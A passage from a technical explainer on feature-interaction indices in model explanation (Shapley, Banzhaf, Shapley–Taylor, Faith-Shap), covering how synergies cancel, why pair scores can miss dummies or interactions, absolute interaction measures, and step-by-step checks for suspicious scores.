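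At the end, every synergy that joins i to another feature is zero, so i is a dummy by the synergy form of the definition. Such a system of equations is called triangular, since each equation adds one new unknown. The proof works for any weighted sum of derivatives in which the weights for each set have a nonzero sum, even if the weights depend on more than set sizes.

Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, give formulas for going back from scores to synergies. For the Shapley interaction index, m(S) is a sum of the scores of S and all larger sets around it. The multiplier is 1 for S itself, −1/2 for sets with one more feature, 1/6 for two more, 0 for three more and −1/30 for four more. These are the Bernoulli numbers. In the cancellation example, the triple scores 2, so

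m(12) = I(12) − ½ × I(123) = 0 − 1 = −1

The score of the triple reveals the synergy that the pair's zero conceals.

The zeros have to be exact, though. With the Banzhaf interaction index, the multiplier for a set with k more features is (−1/2)^k. For a pair among 20 features, the absolute values of the multipliers add up to 1.5¹⁸, or about 1,478. So even if every score were within 0.001 of zero, the pair's synergy could be almost 1.5. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but it means a long list of small scores does not prove that a feature is nearly a dummy.

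The result also doesn't save any work. With 20 features, it requires 524,287 interaction scores to be zero. Anyone who can evaluate the model on enough sets to compute those scores exactly can check directly whether the feature's marginal contribution is constant.

### Why pairs are not enough

Most reports only include interactions up to order 2. With 20 features, such a report gives 19 pair scores for each feature. If the index is linear and satisfies the dummy axiom, each of these scores is a weighted sum of the 524,287 synergies that involve the feature and at least one other. Because there are far fewer scores than synergies, all 19 scores can be zero even when some of the synergies are not, whichever weights the index uses.

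Using several indices may not help either. Consider five features and the game

v = x₁(x₂ − x₄)(x₃ − x₅)

where x_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Multiplying out gives four synergies:

- m(123) = 1
- m(134) = −1
- m(145) = 1
- m(125) = −1

Every pair that contains feature 1 lies in exactly two of these sets, one with a synergy of 1 and one with a synergy of −1. A linear, symmetric index that satisfies the dummy axiom gives both synergies the same weight, so the pair scores zero. Feature 1 alone also scores zero because the four synergies sum to zero. At order 2, all the indices in the table above therefore give feature 1 the same scores as a null feature.

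But without feature 1 the output is always 0. Adding it to {2, 3} raises the output to 1, and adding it to {3, 4} lowers the output to −1. The Shapley interaction index gives {2, 3} and {4, 5} a score of 1/2, and {3, 4} and {2, 5} a score of −1/2. A reader would see four interacting pairs and a feature that seems useless, even though that feature switches on all four interactions. Computing scores up to order 3 solves the problem here, because {1, 2, 3} then scores 1.

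Pairs are enough if the analyst can show that the game has no synergies among three or more features. This holds, for instance, when the model is a sum of terms that each use at most two inputs and absent features take fixed reference values. Without such synergies, a pair's score equals its synergy, at least for indices whose weights add up to 1.

### Measuring strength instead of sign

Another way to avoid cancellation is to ignore the signs. *An axiomatic approach to the measurement of the amount of interaction* (Kojadinovic, 2005) proposes a measure of how strongly players or criteria interact, whatever the direction. *Interaction indices for multichoice games* (Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2019) axiomatises an absolute interaction index, which adds up the absolute values of the derivatives, with the same weights as the Shapley interaction index when each feature is either present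 or absent. In the cancellation example, it gives {1, 2} and {1, 3} a score of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and {2, 3} a score of (0 + 2)/2 = 1. The ordinary index gives 0, 0 and 1, even though the three pairs interact equally strongly by the absolute measure.

With an absolute index, pairs are enough to identify a dummy. The index's weights are all positive, so a pair scores zero only if its derivative is zero against every background. If every pair containing i scores zero, adding another feature to a background never changes what i adds, so i must be a dummy. With 20 features, identifying a dummy this way takes 19 zero scores instead of 524,287. Each score still depends on all 262,144 backgrounds, but a sample of them can be enough to show that the score isn't zero.

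But an absolute score doesn't show whether two features reinforce each other or overlap. The index also isn't linear, so the absolute interactions of a sum of two models may not equal the sum of their absolute interactions. Ridaoui and colleagues therefore have to replace linearity with weaker conditions, such as requiring scores to add up when neither game has negative synergies.

Noise is also a bigger problem, because errors in absolute values don't cancel. With the output error of 0.05 used earlier, the derivative of a pair that contains a dummy has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the errors are normally distributed, its absolute value averages about 0.08. More draws would bring an ordinary score closer to zero, but the absolute score would settle at about 0.08.

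Ridaoui and colleagues' own example shows a kind of cancellation that has nothing to do with backgrounds. An engineer rates a system by its latency and its quality, each on a scale from 0 (not met) to 2 (fully met):

| Overall satisfaction | Quality 0 | Quality 1 | Quality 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Latency 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Latency 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Raising either criterion from 0 to 1 has no effect unless the other rises too, so the derivative at the bottom of the scale is 1. Starting from 1 on both criteria, raising either one to 2 has the same effect as raising both, so the derivative there is −1. The other two steps have derivatives of 0. Ridaoui and colleagues' signed index uses only the ends of the scale and gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Their absolute index adds the absolute values of the four derivatives and gives 2.

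If an explanation of this model uses 0 as the reference value and 2 as the input, both criteria are dummies in the game. Taking absolute values in that game would not help, because its only derivative is zero. The analyst has to include values in between, for example by also explaining the input (1, 1), where the pair scores 1.

### What a non-zero pair score shows

If a linear index satisfies the dummy axiom and gives {i, j} a non-zero score, neither feature is a dummy in the game. At least one set that contains both features has a non-zero synergy, and that set may be the pair itself or a larger set.

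In the cancellation example, the Shapley interaction index gives {2, 3} a score of 1 although m(23) = 0. The score comes entirely from m(123) = 2, half of which the index assigns to {2, 3}. Features 2 and 3 therefore interact only when feature 1 is present, and their effects are additive without it.

Indices differ in how much of a synergy among more than two features they assign to each pair of those features. The table gives the share for one pair. These shares follow from the formulas that Fujimoto and colleagues, Dhamdhere and colleagues, and *Faith-Shap* give for their indices.

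| Index | Set of 2 | Set of 3 | Set of 4 | Set of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Chaining interaction | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/10 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/5 |
| Synergy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| External interaction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One joint effect can therefore give every pair of its features a non-zero score. If a model outputs 1 only when ten features are all present, the Shapley interaction index gives each of the 45 pairs 1/9. The scores look like 45 weak interactions and add up to 5, although there is only one effect, of size 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that this inflation grows with the number of features in the joint effect. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/45, so the scores add up to 1, but a reader still can't tell from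 them that the effect needs all ten features.

Raising the order can distinguish between the two explanations. In the cancellation example, Shapley–Taylor gives {2, 3} a score of 2/3 at order 2. At order 3, it gives the pair a score equal to its synergy, which is 0, and gives the triple a score of 2. A large change like this means the lower-order score came from a larger set.

If the weights are probabilities, a score of 0.3 means that the pair's derivative is at least 0.3 against some background. The derivative could still be negative against other backgrounds. In the cancellation example, the chaining and Shapley–Taylor scores for {1, 2} have opposite signs.

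The sign also has to be read together with the features' separate effects. Suppose two features each lower a predicted house price by 3, but together they lower it by only 4. The derivative is −4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 2, which is positive although the features' effects partly overlap. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this pattern in their random forest for house prices. When the predicted price was below average, the separate effects were negative and the pair interactions were mostly positive. They suspect that correlated features are the reason. Since they replaced absent features with fixed averages, correlation can't have produced these scores directly. It may have led the forest to learn overlapping rules, and the scores reflect that overlap in the model.

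### Checks for a suspicious score

For a zero between two features that ought to interact, it makes sense to begin with the cheapest checks:

1. Find out whether the program calculated the zero or filled it in, for example because it never sampled the pair or dropped small terms.
2. Compare both features with their reference values. A feature that equals its reference value cannot interact in a baseline game.
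3. Compute the pair's derivative with no other features present and again with all the others present. This takes eight model calls. If either result is non-zero, the features do interact, and an exact score of zero comes from cancellation or from an index that ignores that background.
4. If both results are zero, compute the derivative against randomly chosen backgrounds and look at the individual values instead of their average.
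5. Repeat the calculation with other inputs or reference values, in case the interaction occurs only between the two values used so far.

In the fourth check, 300 draws are a reasonable start. If at least 1% of backgrounds had a non-zero derivative, the chance of missing them all would be at most about 5%. Interactions that need many features are easier to miss. In a product of ten features, a pair's derivative is non-zero only when the other eight are all present. If each feature is present with probability 1/2, this happens in one background in 256, and 300 draws miss it about 31% of the time.

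Sampling a feature's marginal contribution is a simpler way to find out whether it is a dummy than going through its pairs. In a deterministic game, two different values prove that the feature is not a dummy. Equal values leave some doubt unless they cover every background.

For a non-zero score between features that should not interact, the order is different:

1. Run the program again with new random seeds and compare the score with its standard error, because sampling error alone can give a dummy a non-zero score.
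2. Check which game and output scale the program uses. A conditional game can give an interaction to a feature that the model ignores, and converting logits to probabilities can create interactions between additive features.
3. Compute the pair's derivative with no other features present, which takes four model calls. If it is non-zero, the two features interact without help from any others.
4. If it is zero, add the other features to the background one at a time. With 20 features this takes 72 more calls. A non-zero derivative identifies a third feature that the interaction depends on.
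5. If all of these derivatives are zero, try larger random backgrounds. The interaction may need four or more features.
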